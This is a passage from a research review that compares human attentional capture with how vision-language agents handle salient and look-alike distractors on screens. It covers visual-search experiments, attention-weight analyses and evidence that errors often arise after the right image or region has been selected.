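In *The attentional capture debate*, Lamy (2021) argues that the review glosses over important differences between the theories. Lamy also thinks it relies too much on whether an experiment shows capture or suppression overall, and too little on what makes the effect larger or smaller. Theeuwes still maintains in later articles that people cannot avoid capture when the target pops out and the distractor is even more salient, which suggests the dispute is not over. But both camps now accept that salient objects often fail to capture attention, so an object's conspicuousness is not enough to explain behaviour without some account of the task.

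### Do task-relevant distractors interfere most?

Few of these experiments directly compared relevant and irrelevant distractors, but *Attentional Capture From Inside vs. Outside the Attentional Focus* (Manini, Botta and colleagues, 2021) did. People searched a group of letters for a target, and the search was either easy or hard. On some trials an irrelevant picture appeared outside the group, and on others one of the letters was red. Manini and colleagues call the red letter potentially relevant because it was sometimes the target.

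In the first experiment, the irrelevant distractor, an outside picture, slowed people by about 16 milliseconds in the easy search and 17 in the hard one. The potentially relevant distractor, a red letter that was not the target, slowed them by 34 and 73 milliseconds. Across seven versions of the experiment, each with an easy and a hard search, the potentially relevant distractor slowed people more in all 14 comparisons. It slowed them by 27 to 93 milliseconds, and the irrelevant one by 4 to 22.

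These distractors also differed in kind and location, however. One was a picture outside the group, and the other was a letter inside it. In the last version, both were red letters, and the gap remained. The outside letter slowed people by 12 milliseconds in the easy search and 6 in the hard one, compared with 29 and 50 for the inside letter. So the kind of object does not explain the gap, but location still might, because people were searching inside the group and had no reason to look outside it.

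McDonald and colleagues measured wrong responses, which are closer to an agent's wrong clicks than delays are. Their participants pressed a button when they saw a particular letter of a particular size, such as a small H. They also pressed it by mistake on 26.3% of trials with a look-alike, such as a large H. A conspicuous letter in another colour caused no additional mistakes, since they pressed the button on 5.6% of those trials and on 6.0% of trials with no special distractor. Sawaki and Luck's original experiment showed the same pattern, with 14.8% for look-alikes and 5.0% for letters in another colour.

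Some of the wrong presses probably happened because people misjudged the look-alike's size after attending to it. The look-alike produced an N2pc, so people did attend to it, but judging size was difficult, since they detected only 60.2% of the real targets. Resemblance can interfere at both stages, first by attracting attention and then by making the distractor harder to reject.

People's eyes also stay longer on a distractor that resembles what they are looking for. In an experiment cited by Stefani and Sauter (2023) in *Relative contributions of oculomotor capture and disengagement to distractor-related dwell times*, they stayed for 120 milliseconds on a distractor that shared the target's features and for 80 to 90 on one that was unlike it. In their own experiment, Stefani and Sauter placed a distractor either away from the centre of the display or where people were already looking, so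 that they only had to move their eyes away from it. By comparing the two cases, they attributed about 52 milliseconds of the time on a distractor to capture and about 18 to disengagement, the process of rejecting it and moving on.

Lamy, Darnell and colleagues (2018) reason in *Testing the Attentional Dwelling Hypothesis of Attentional Capture* that if attention stays on an object until the person has accepted or rejected it, it should stay longer on a distractor that more closely resembles the target. Earlier support for the idea came from making the whole search harder, which does not show that one particular distractor was harder to reject.

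Even the experiments that started the case for automatic capture contain evidence that task-relevant distractors interfere more. In *Cross-dimensional perceptual selectivity* (Theeuwes, 1991), people looked for an item with a unique colour, and a distractor identical to the target slowed them more than one with a unique brightness. When the target's unique feature was brightness, however, the two kinds of distractor interfered about equally. An identical distractor also stops the target from being unique, so it disrupts pop-out as well as competing for attention.

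The evidence supports the claim well for stationary distractors that differ in colour, shape or brightness. It comes from delays, wrong responses, eye movements and the cueing experiment, which have different weaknesses. But "relevant" sometimes means having the target's colour, sometimes being in a place where the target could be, and sometimes looking almost identical to it. No single experiment here separates all three meanings.

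Sudden onsets are the best-established exception. Yantis (1993), in *Stimulus-Driven Attentional Capture and Attentional Control Settings*, defended earlier evidence that an object appearing abruptly captures attention in searches where unusual colours and brightness do not. Folk and colleagues had found that onset cues did not capture attention when people were looking for a colour, but Manini and colleagues report that Folk's side has since accepted that rare onsets may capture attention whatever people are looking for. A web pop-up is a sudden onset for a person who sees it open, but an agent that receives one still screenshot at a time could tell that the pop-up is new only by comparing the screenshot with an earlier one. The strongest evidence for automatic capture in humans may therefore not apply to such agents.

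Very strong salience is a more doubtful exception. Benchi Wang and Theeuwes found that people reported fewer letters from a singleton among four items but more from a singleton among ten, where it stands out more. Brad Stilwell and Gaspelin disputed this and found that people could avoid capture in displays of up to 30 items. In *Attentional capture is modulated by stimulus saliency in visual search*, Forschack, Gundlach and colleagues (2022) point out that the suppression effect still shrank as displays grew. They also warn against comparing displays of different sizes, because adding items changes both how hard the search is and how much the singleton stands out.

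Stilwell and Anderson (2025), in *Signal suppression makes search less effortful*, avoided this problem by keeping six items and changing only the singleton's colour. Among blue shapes, for example, a red singleton is highly salient and a teal one much less so. People searching for a particular shape avoided looking at the highly salient singleton more than the less salient one. They were also more willing to squeeze a hand grip hard in order to search with the more salient singleton present. More salience can therefore make an object easier to avoid, at least when people know what they are looking for.

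Past rewards, one of the sources of guidance in Guided Search, are another exception. Benoni notes that they affect attention even when this conflicts with the current goal. A rewarded object doesn't have to be conspicuous or relevant to the present task.

### The capture explanation as three premises

To explain an agent's wrong click by capture, one has to assume three things:

1. The agent ranks regions of the screen by priority.
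2. Salience alone raises a region's rank, even against the goal.
3. The agent acts on whichever region ranks highest.

The first premise is that the agent has something like the priority map in Guided Search. The human experiments are mainly evidence about the second premise, which they support only for some displays and some ways of searching. Contingent capture replaces the second premise with a narrower one, that a region gains rank only if it has a property the agent is looking for.

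The third premise leaves out the recognition stage of Guided Search, where people can reject an item that drew their attention. Theeuwes's red square delayed people but did not significantly increase their errors. If an agent made a similar check, a salient item could capture its attention without causing a wrong click, so click counts can test the second premise only together with the third.

The table below gives the predicted clicks on a distractor under each theory of capture, assuming the first and third premises are true. The user wants a plain grey checkout button. "High salience" means the distractor stands out more than this button.

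| Distractor | Example | Automatic capture | Contingent capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| High salience, low resemblance | A bright banner for a film | Many wrong clicks | Few |
| High salience, high resemblance | A large, bright box containing a similar checkout button | Many | Some or many, depending on how closely it matches |
| Low salience, high resemblance | A second grey button of the same shape | Few | Some or many, depending on how closely it matches |
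| Low salience, low resemblance | A small grey link to the privacy policy | Few | Few |

The predictions for contingent capture are less definite because the target is on the screen too. In the cueing experiment, the cue appeared before the target, so the two did not compete. On a web page, the real button usually matches the goal better than any distractor, so a look-alike should capture attention only if it matches almost as well. If we keep the invented values and noise from the priority calculation but put all the weight on goals, the look-alike outranks the target about 8% of the time and the banner almost never does.

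The two theories differ most clearly in their predictions about the banner and the second grey button. A click on the Samsung box from the shopping example fits either theory, because the box is both salient and similar to the target. To test salience, an experimenter should therefore use an irrelevant element and vary only how conspicuous it is.

Clicks on the second grey button would count against the second premise, but they would not establish contingent capture. The agent may have selected the button because it has the right shape, or it may have considered both buttons and mistaken one for the other. In the human experiments, a "match" usually means a shared colour, shape or sudden onset. A button can also resemble the target in its label or function, and the capture experiments were not designed to study errors caused by that kind of resemblance.

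## Whether vision-language models show pop-out and goal-directed priorities

The capture explanation assumes that an agent ranks the regions of a screen by priority. This is harder to test in a VLM than in a person, because a model has no eyes to track and receives the whole image at once. Researchers have instead given models the search displays that psychologists use, asked them to point to the places they would examine, and compared their attention weights with human gaze.

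Two findings would support the premise. If salience contributes to a model's priorities, the model should easily find a target in a unique colour, however many other items surround it. If goals contribute, the regions the model favours should change with its instructions.

### Finding a conspicuous target

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked models to find a digital 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s. Each image contained up to 99 distractors, all rotated at random, and the model had to name the quarter of the image that held the target. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In one condition, the target was the only digit of its colour. In another, all the digits were the same colour, so only shape could identify the target. In a third, the target had a unique combination of colour and shape, such as a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s.

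GPT-4o found the uniquely coloured digit 85% of the time, and its accuracy did not change with the number of distractors. In the other two conditions, its accuracy fell as distractors were added. People show pop-out in their response times, but constant accuracy is the closest equivalent in a model that gives a single answer.

The effect also depended on how much the target stood out. When GPT-4o had to find the largest circle in a display, it was right 83% of the time if the target was much larger than the rest, again regardless of how many circles there were. If the target was only slightly larger, accuracy dropped to 43% and fell further as circles were added. Ninety people who saw displays for a limited time showed a similar pattern.

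Other models showed pop-out less clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the uniquely coloured digit 68% of the time, doing slightly worse in fuller displays, and Llama 3.2 90B found it 55% of the time. Two smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.2 11B, did little better than guessing. Some errors came from a bias towards one part of the image. In both harder conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the bottom-left quarter more than half the time, although the target was there on only about a quarter of trials. An agent with this kind of bias could click a distractor just because of its position, so an experiment on salience has to vary where the distractor appears.

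Burden and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activity of Llama 90B's layers. The information needed to find the target was available in earlier layers when the target had a unique colour than when it was defined by shape. This resembles the early registration of basic features in Guided Search. But the classifiers show only that the information is present, and the model may not use it to decide what to process next.

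Results look much worse for photographs than for artificial grids. Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, showed models a group of similar objects with one odd one out and asked which features made it different. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and penalised both missing features and wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 89.2 on the grids, where the odd item differed in colour, size or orientation. It scored 47.6 on photographs, where the odd item could differ in several of seven ways at once.

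GPT-4o's score on photographs is weak evidence that it failed to find the odd object. When Dahou and colleagues supplied the object's coordinates, the model scored 47.3, so knowing the location did not help. Drawing a red box around the object lowered the score to 42.6. The main difficulty was probably naming the difference, which requires more than noticing it. Still, most of the good results on pop-out come from plain shapes on a white background, and a web page is closer to a cluttered photograph.

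### Reasoning tokens in place of reaction time

Many current models write more reasoning for some questions than for others. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the number of reasoning tokens as a stand-in for reaction time. If a model checks items one by one, it should use more tokens for each added item, just as a person would take more time.

The models had to say whether a display of 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters contained a red T. The other letters were black Ts in the feature search, and a mix of red Ls and black Ts in the conjunction search. Every model was perfect on the feature search at every display size. On the conjunction search with 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time.

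When the target was present in the conjunction search, GPT-5.5 used 4.98 more tokens for each additional letter, or about 140 more for 32 letters than for four. In the feature search, no model used more than half an extra token per letter. Crowded displays also contain more small shapes to make out, so Wick blurred the images to test whether that explained the increase. Mild blurring did not raise GPT-5.5's token count, but severe blurring did. Most of the extra tokens therefore seem to come from searching, not from reading small letters.

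The models differed from people when the target was absent. People take longer to confirm that something is missing because they have to check more of the display. In the human data, each added item lengthened the search by 25.7 milliseconds when the target was absent and 9.2 when it was present. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, using 2.94 tokens per letter when the target was absent and 4.98 when it was present. Wick suggests that models may find one candidate and use their reasoning to justify it, but stop early if they find none.

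The reversal did not appear when GPT-5.5 searched for a black T among black Ls. It used 12.5 tokens per letter when the T was absent and 3.8 when it was present, and people likewise take longer per letter when the target is absent. The reversal in the conjunction search may therefore depend on the display, so it is not good evidence that models in general do not search exhaustively.

Claude Opus 4.8, which adjusts how much it reasons, used only about five tokens on a typical trial in the conjunction search and three or four in the search for a black T. It answered nearly all of these trials correctly, so the low token counts cannot mean that it failed to process the letters. It may have processed them in its layers before writing anything, and token counts do not measure that computation.

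*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that visual distractors lower accuracy without making the reasoning longer. A conspicuous object could therefore mislead a model without increasing its token count.

Both frontier models had trouble with orientation, a feature that reliably guides people's visual search, which is a further reason for caution about comparing the models with humans. People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones but have more difficulty finding a vertical bar among tilted ones. Both models had the most trouble confirming that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one. GPT-5.5 got these trials right but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 in the opposite arrangement. Claude Opus 4.8 got 51 of 100 right, because it often reported a tilted bar that was not there. The questions in the two tasks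 were worded differently, which may have contributed to these results.

### Do models use colour to narrow a search?

Finding a uniquely coloured target does not require all the abilities that Guided Search attributes to people. According to Guided Search, people also use colour to skip items that cannot be the target, as in the search for the purple 2. A model with a priority map should also skip such items.

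GPT-5.5's results are mixed on whether it uses colour to narrow its search. A searcher who uses colour can ignore the black letters in the conjunction display and look for a T among the red ones, which are about half of the total. Each extra letter should then add about half as many tokens as in the all-black display. On trials without a target, each extra letter added less than a quarter as many (2.94 against 12.5). On trials with a target, it added slightly more (4.98 against 3.8), although the margins of error overlap. The two displays also contained different mixtures of distractors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour.

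In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) ran a better test, giving the same images to 1,250 people and three small Google models that answered without reasoning. The target was a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in three-dimensional scenes, among 4 to 256 items. In one condition, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. In another, blue circles replaced some of each group, so yellow items made up about a third of the display instead of half.

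People found the second condition easier because they could ignore everything blue and had fewer yellow items left to check. The models did worse in it, apparently because the display contained a third kind of distractor. This is the clearest sign that these models did not use colour to narrow the search as people do. Stronger models that reason before answering may do better, but nobody has tested them on these images.

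### Shared difficulty and shared mechanism

The conditions that were hard for people were generally also hard for the models. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between human and model error rates across 18 combinations of search condition and scene type. Model errors correlated even more strongly with human response times, at 0.91. When the target had a unique colour, the models' error rate stayed below 5% at every display size. In the hardest conjunction searches, it reached 40% to 50%.

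The models may have learned the same principles that guide human attention, or some images may be hard for any system. A yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares shares a feature with every distractor, so any system that compares items with a description of the target will have more trouble finding it than if all the distractors were blue circles. The correlation does not distinguish these explanations, because both predict roughly the same order of difficulty. It is also based on averages for whole conditions, which do not show how people and models reached their answers.

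The details favour the second interpretation. When the scenes were complex, the models often gave the same answer regardless of the image. In the simpler conjunction search with 256 items, they answered "present" far too often: they were wrong on more than half of the images without a target but on no more than 9% of those with one. In the hardest three-dimensional search, they answered "absent" too often, missing up to 79% of the targets but almost always answering correctly when there was none. People took longer over most target-absent displays and were more accurate on them. The models could not take longer because they had to answer in a single pass.

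People were also better at finding targets near the centre of the screen, while the models' errors were spread fairly evenly across the image. That fits with the models having no blurred peripheral vision.

A model could have trouble with conjunctions without searching item by item. Declan Campbell and colleagues proposed in 2024 that VLMs have a binding problem, in which a model can confuse the colour of one object with the shape of another because it represents both with the same internal resources. Adding objects with overlapping features would increase the confusion, even if the model processes them in parallel. A model that answers in one pass also cannot attend to one object at a time, which is how people combine features according to feature integration theory.

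None of this refutes the first premise, which requires an agent to have priorities but not for them to work as human ones do. An agent could rank regions in parallel and click the highest-ranked one without moving attention from one to the next. The search experiments show that colour and size differences affect whether a model finds its target, but not that the model first ranks the items and then acts on the ranking.

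### Where models point when the goal changes

In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Han Zhang (2026) tested two models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B, on 4,887 photographs of ordinary scenes. Researchers had already recorded the eye movements of ten people who searched each scene for an object, such as a bottle or a clock, and ten others who viewed it freely to prepare for a memory test. Zhang gave the models similar instructions and asked for the coordinates of the places they would examine.

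Zhang combined each model's points into a map and did the same with the places where people looked. A correlation of 1 means that two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the headings of the last four columns, the model's instruction comes first and the human task second.

| Model | Target | Search, search | Search, free viewing | Free viewing, free viewing | Free viewing, search |
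|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | Present | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gemma | Present | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Qwen | Absent | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gemma | Absent | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

In every comparison, the models' maps matched human maps better when the model and the people had the same goal. When the target was in the scene, people looked straight at it, and the model's search instruction was to point to it if it was clearly visible. The correlation of 0.73 for those scenes therefore mostly shows that the model could find the target.

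The scenes without a target are a stricter test because the model had to choose plausible locations for the object. When Qwen searched one of them for a bottle, its written reasoning suggested places near the table and behind the dishes. Its search map still matched human searches much better than free viewing, at 0.45 against 0.19. DeepGaze II, a model trained on human eye movements during free viewing, reached 0.30 on target-absent searches. Qwen and Gemma were not trained on these eye movements, so they probably drew on general knowledge of where objects belong. Scene structure is also one of the five sources of guidance in Guided Search.

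Asking a model where it would look doesn't show where it actually looks. Qwen often concluded that the target was absent before listing places where it might have been. The order of its points had almost nothing in common with the order in which people searched. Both findings suggest that the model was reporting a judgement about the scene that it had reached without a sequence of glances. It may have learned from text and images how people usually search a kitchen.

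However, reported coordinates are the behaviour that matters for a computer-use agent, since it also clicks by writing coordinates. Zhang's results are good evidence that the goal has a large effect on the coordinates models report, as top-down control predicts. They are much weaker evidence about bottom-up control. In free viewing, the models favoured prominent objects, and Qwen's reasoning described a pie as eye-catching, but the instruction had asked for the places most likely to draw attention.

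### Comparing attention weights with human gaze

Attention weights might reveal priorities that do not appear in a model's answers. Zhang built a second set of maps from the attention weights between words in the instruction and parts of the image. These maps matched human gaze less well than the models' answers did, but they changed with the goal in the same direction. Zhang chose the layers that best matched people on a separate set of 54 images, so the result shows that some layers carry information about the goal, but not that those layers determine the answer.

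Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four small captioning models on the same data, pairing each of two kinds of image encoder with each of two kinds of text decoder. The decoders were a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that produces a caption one word at a time from a running memory. Forty-nine people described 200 photographs while a camera tracked their eyes. Some described the whole scene, and others described what a person in it was paying attention to. The models did the same two tasks.

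The attention maps of the LSTM models reached 81% to 89% of the human ceiling, and those of the transformer models reached 47% to 74%. The ceiling is how well one person's gaze predicts another's, a correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.27, so these percentages describe a modest similarity. For each transformer, Christian and colleagues reported the head that best matched human gaze out of 32, so an average head would have matched less well.

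The maps that better matched human gaze were hardly selective. An LSTM model spread its attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 patches in an image, while human gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The model could still score well because the comparison used only how the patches ranked, so a tiny difference in weight counted as much as a large one. The transformer maps were more concentrated and changed more between the two tasks, but they predicted human gaze less well. So a map can resemble human gaze without picking out a few regions for further processing, as a priority map would.

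The best captioning model predicted gaze better than all three standard salience programs when people described someone's attention. When people described the whole scene, the model did no better than one of those programs, which scores each location by how much it differs from the rest of the image. The model's similarity to human gaze may therefore reflect visual contrast in the image more than any shared way of setting priorities.

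*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) comes closer to showing that salience and goals jointly direct attention inside a VLM. Models had to choose which of several points in one image corresponded to a marked point in another. Attention went first to conspicuous marked locations, and their content then affected how much attention each received. When researchers marked the location that matched a wrong option, that option's attention moved there, and the model sometimes chose that option.

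This looks like a priority map that combines two sources of guidance. But the marks were part of the task, and the model needed one of them to identify what to compare. A model would behave the same way whether it attended to the marks because they were useful or because they stood out, so contingent capture and automatic capture predict this result equally well.

### No direct test of capture

In the search experiments on models, the conspicuous item was the target. A model that finds a red T among black Ts is doing its task. Finding it does not imply capture, which would mean that a red item drew the model away while it was looking for something else.

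The obvious experiment is to give a VLM Theeuwes's display and ask for the coordinates of the green circle. If salience captures the model, it should point to the red square more often than to an average green square, and its accuracy should fall when the red square appears. A second version would mix several shapes, as Bacon and Egeth did. If the model wrongly clicked the red square only in the first version, it would probably be looking for any item that differs from the others.

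A search of preprints up to November 2026 found no experiment that did this with a VLM. The display would have to be hard enough for the model to make some mistakes, since frontier models are nearly perfect on simple searches. Asking for coordinates would also be more informative than asking for a yes or no, because a distractor can corrupt an answer even when the model has identified the relevant image, as Huynh, Cohen and colleagues found in *Back to the Question* (2026).

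The closest match in method is *From Visual Search to Movement Control* (2026), which models human search. It describes a priority map for artificial agents, fitted to the first eye movements of 333 people in 11 experiments. People in the test group looked first at an irrelevant colour singleton on 7.5% of trials, compared with an average of 14.6% for each ordinary distractor. The fitted map reproduced this avoidance and its increase with the singleton's salience. An artificial agent can therefore have a priority map without being prone to capture. But the designers built the map in and fitted it to people, so the result doesn't show what a VLM learns by itself.

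*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether four vision-language models would mention a conspicuous object that was irrelevant to their task. The models received chest images with a small yellow star or a faint disc added to the lung. When asked to count pairs of ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, all four mentioned the star on 79% to 96% of the images.

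The star therefore did not dominate the models' answers, even though they could usually report it. This is evidence against a crude version of capture in which anything conspicuous dominates the output. But Shin measured whether the models mentioned the star, not whether it made their rib counts worse, so that question remains open. A model may also have left the star out because the instruction asked only for a count.

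Other experiments paired the answer with a conspicuous distractor. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) showed models an image of a question and a passage, with one wrong word in black and the rest of the text faint. They report that low contrast made models rely more on salient words and answer incorrectly more often. But they had chosen a wrong word that was similar in meaning to the right one, and the faint text was harder to read, so an error could come from salience, from the similarity or from not being able to read the passage.

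The flanker task is the classic interference test that researchers have given to VLMs most directly. In the version described in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), a model must identify a central arrow or other symbol and ignore the ones around it. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier results as showing a robust effect across many models, which do worse when the surrounding symbols conflict with the central one. These flankers interfere because they are the same kind of symbol as the target and suggest a different answer. They do not stand out from the target, so the effect fits resemblance to the task better than salience.

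## Where a distractor does its damage inside a model

The flanker task suggests a failure that the capture explanation leaves out. In post-selection interference, a model may identify the right item and still answer wrongly because something else in the input affects its response. The third premise of the capture explanation is that an agent acts on whichever region ranks highest, so a wrong click means that the wrong region ranked highest. If distractors often cause errors after the right region has ranked highest, that premise fails for those errors.

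### One gaze and many attention heads

Capture impairs people's performance partly because their vision is blurred away from the point of gaze. If a banner draws their eyes, they cannot read the label on a distant button until they look back. For a VLM, by contrast, the patches showing the button contain as much detail as they would without the banner, unless the banner covers the button.

In people, attending to one item first delays attention to the others. In a transformer, one head may attend mostly to a banner while another in the same layer attends mostly to a button, and the model combines their outputs. Something like this sequence occurs only when the model writes, because each new word becomes part of the input for the next.

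A transformer has no obvious equivalent of a person's attention being in the wrong place, because each head gives some weight to every token it can attend to. A distractor can still change the output, but not by making the model stop attending to the target.

### Selecting or grouping?

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that "attention" is the wrong name for what happens in vision transformers, which many VLMs use as image encoders. In their account, each image patch gives the most weight to patches with similar features and takes in information from them. This makes similar patches even more alike and forms groups, such as all the red shapes. Information flows only from the image towards the output, so the viewer's goals cannot influence the grouping.

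Researchers tested models from five families on grids of 49 shapes in which one shape had an odd colour, orientation or size. The models' self-attention generally gave more salience to the ordinary shapes or the background than to the odd shape, which is the one that stands out to people. This counts against the second premise, that salience alone raises a region's rank, at least for the image encoder. But the salience maps averaged many channels, which could hide a few that responded strongly to the odd shape.

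The argument about goals also applies only to the encoder. A VLM receives the goal as text and combines it with the image tokens in later layers, which is how the models in Zhang's experiment could point to different places when their instructions changed.

Even in the encoder, attention depends on more than similarity. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) found that early layers in many of these networks favour similar tokens, but note that attending to dissimilar tokens can provide useful context. Grouping by similarity may also have a human counterpart. *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* uses the similarity between patches to predict how people's attention spreads across an object.

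### Why a large attention weight may have little effect

Attention heads do have a form of competition, because each head's weights must add up to one. Softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into weights, divides the exponential of each token's score by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Raising one token's score therefore lowers the weights of all the others. Suppose a button scores 2 and two other tokens score 1. Since $e^2$ is 7.39 and $e^1$ is 2.72, the button's weight is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 2.72), or 0.58. If one of the other tokens now scores 2 as well, the button's weight drops to 0.42, although its own score has not changed. Adding tokens also lowers the button's weight. If the button scores 2 and nine other tokens score 1, its weight is 0.23.

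A token's effect depends on its content as well as its attention weight, so the token with the largest weight does not always have the largest effect. An attention head multiplies each token's value $v_j$ by its weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. If a later layer responds to a direction $u$ in that sum, token $j$ contributes $w_j(u\cdot v_j)$. A banner with a weight of 0.6 contributes only 0.06 if $u\cdot v_j$ is 0.1. A line of small print with a weight of 0.2 contributes −0.2 if $u\cdot v_j$ is −1, which is more than three times as large an effect in the opposite direction.

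In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention maps reveal when a model is right. Across 3,090 items and three small models, there was almost exactly zero correlation between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether it answered correctly. Yet hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another. The models needed information from those patches, but the maps did not show whether the models would use it correctly.

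A model can pay more attention to the relevant words and still answer less accurately. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only the capitalisation of the words a language model needed to answer a question. In Qwen2.5-7B, alternating capitals, as in "wRoNg", attracted the most additional attention but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points. Ordinary capitals attracted somewhat less attention and, with the other words in lower case, raised accuracy by 1.85 points. The pattern carried over only partly to vision-language models.

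Models can also answer wrongly while giving high attention to the right part of an image. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several VLMs on questions for which people had marked the relevant part of the image. The models' deeper layers gave that part more attention than the rest, even when the answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details in images of three-legged animals but still often gave the wrong number of legs, apparently because it relied on what the animals normally look like.

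These results fit post-selection interference but don't establish it. If a large attention weight need not affect the answer, a large weight on the right region doesn't prove that the model had identified that region. Experiments that change the input or block connections inside the model give stronger evidence.

### Errors that remain after the model finds the right image

Huynh and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment. They collected 9,052 multiple-choice questions about sizes, numbers, positions and other visual properties, each requiring one image. They then added up to five irrelevant images, screened to exclude any that could answer the question. For example, if the question was where a beer bottle was, the other images were not supposed to contain one. They asked each question several times with the answer options in different positions and averaged the results.

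Across the three models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, one distractor image lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and five lowered it by 13.3. Extra images also make the input longer, so Huynh and colleagues repeated the test with plain black images of the same size. Five black images lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so about three quarters of the loss from five distractors came from what the images showed.

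Some of the errors occurred because the model failed to identify the relevant image. With five distractors, LLaVA-OneVision identified it only 26% to 34% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 17% for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL identified it 82% to 99% of the time but still lost 13.1 points of accuracy. Telling Qwen2.5-VL which image to use recovered only 2.3 of those points, or 18% of the loss. Even on questions where it had picked the right image itself, it recovered only 25% of the loss. When Huynh and colleagues removed the other images after a correct choice, accuracy returned to its original level.

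The 18% probably understates how much it helps to know the right image. The prompt that named the image also differed from the usual prompt in other ways, and on three of the five benchmarks it lowered accuracy even with a single distractor. On the other two, naming the image recovered at least about half of the loss. A fairer comparison keeps the prompt the same and changes only the number of distractors. When that number rose from one to five, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell 9.4 points with the usual prompt and 4.5 points with the prompt that named the image.

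So selection matters more than the headline figure suggests, but substantial interference remains. This is clearest in the benchmark about the sizes of simple objects. Qwen2.5-VL could pick the right image more than 99% of the time, and the prompt named that image, but accuracy still fell by 7.7 points when the number of distractors rose from one to five.

### The route through the question

Huynh and colleagues blocked connections in nine middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL to find out how the distractors affected the answer. They set the relevant scores to minus infinity, which makes the softmax weights zero. They tested this on 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without distractors but not with five, and on 4,118 that it answered correctly in both cases.

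| Blocked connection | Failures repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| From distractor images to all other tokens | 56% | 5% |
| From distractor images to text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| From distractor images to the position that produces the answer | 3% | 2% |
| From earlier input to every image | 10% | 57% |

Most of the repairable harm passed through text tokens, but very little went directly to the position that produces the answer. That position gave more than 90% of its attention to text and little to any image. Probably the question's tokens take in information from the distractors, and the model then bases its answer on the altered question. In the beer-bottle example, the token for "bottle" should draw only on the image with the bottle, but it also draws on the other five images.

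The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Blocking image-to-image connections repaired only 10% of the failures, but it also cut off the relevant image from everything before it, which is probably why it turned so many correct answers into wrong ones. The comparison is good evidence for the route through text, but weaker evidence that little harm passes from one image to another.

The attention weights suggest that distractors can cause an error without any one of them receiving more attention than the relevant image. With one distractor, the relevant image received 57% to 66% of the attention from question tokens to images. With five, it received 23% to 39%, which is more than an equal share (17%) but less than the distractors received together. If an answer can go wrong while the relevant image is still the largest single influence, the error does not fit a rule in which the highest-ranked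 region determines the answer.

Huynh and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answer probabilities with distractors as without them. They scored this test more strictly, counting a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the options in every position. With five distractors, the score rose from 51.4% to 67.0%. Training on the same examples without the consistency requirement raised it to 64.1%, so most of the gain came from practice with distractors. After the consistency training, attention from the question tokens shifted from the distractors toward the relevant image. This kind of interference is therefore not fixed by the architecture and depends at least partly on training.

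It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a computer screen. Huynh and colleagues used separate images, while a pop-up and a target button appear in the same screenshot, often side by side. The researchers also chose the distractors at random and did not vary how conspicuous they were or how closely they resembled the target. They ran the blocking experiment on only one model, which is much smaller than those behind leading agents.

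### When the wrong item does win

Interference after selection does not explain every error, even within one task. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave 15 text-only models lists of letters and asked whether each letter matched the one a certain number of places earlier. Each list contained four lures, which were letters that matched one in a wrong position, such as next to the correct position.

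When models missed a true match, the most important attention heads had attended to the wrong place only 7% to 16% of the time. When models wrongly accepted a lure, these heads had attended more to a neighbouring place, usually the lure's, than to the right one 91% to 96% of the time. The lure drew attention because it resembled what the heads select for, which is closer to contingent capture than to automatic capture.

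But the models' internal activity also contained information that could have prevented most of these mistakes. When the target was two places back, a simple classifier reading a typical model's activity identified 95% of the accepted lures as lures. Gong then tried two remedies. Sharpening the main heads' attention barely improved performance. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters improved it in 42 of 43 cases, with a median gain about 12 times as large. So even when attention goes to a look-alike, the error may depend on a later failure to reject it. That later step resembles the recognition stage in Guided Search, though Gong's evidence comes from letters in text, not images.

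### Distractors in the model's written reasoning

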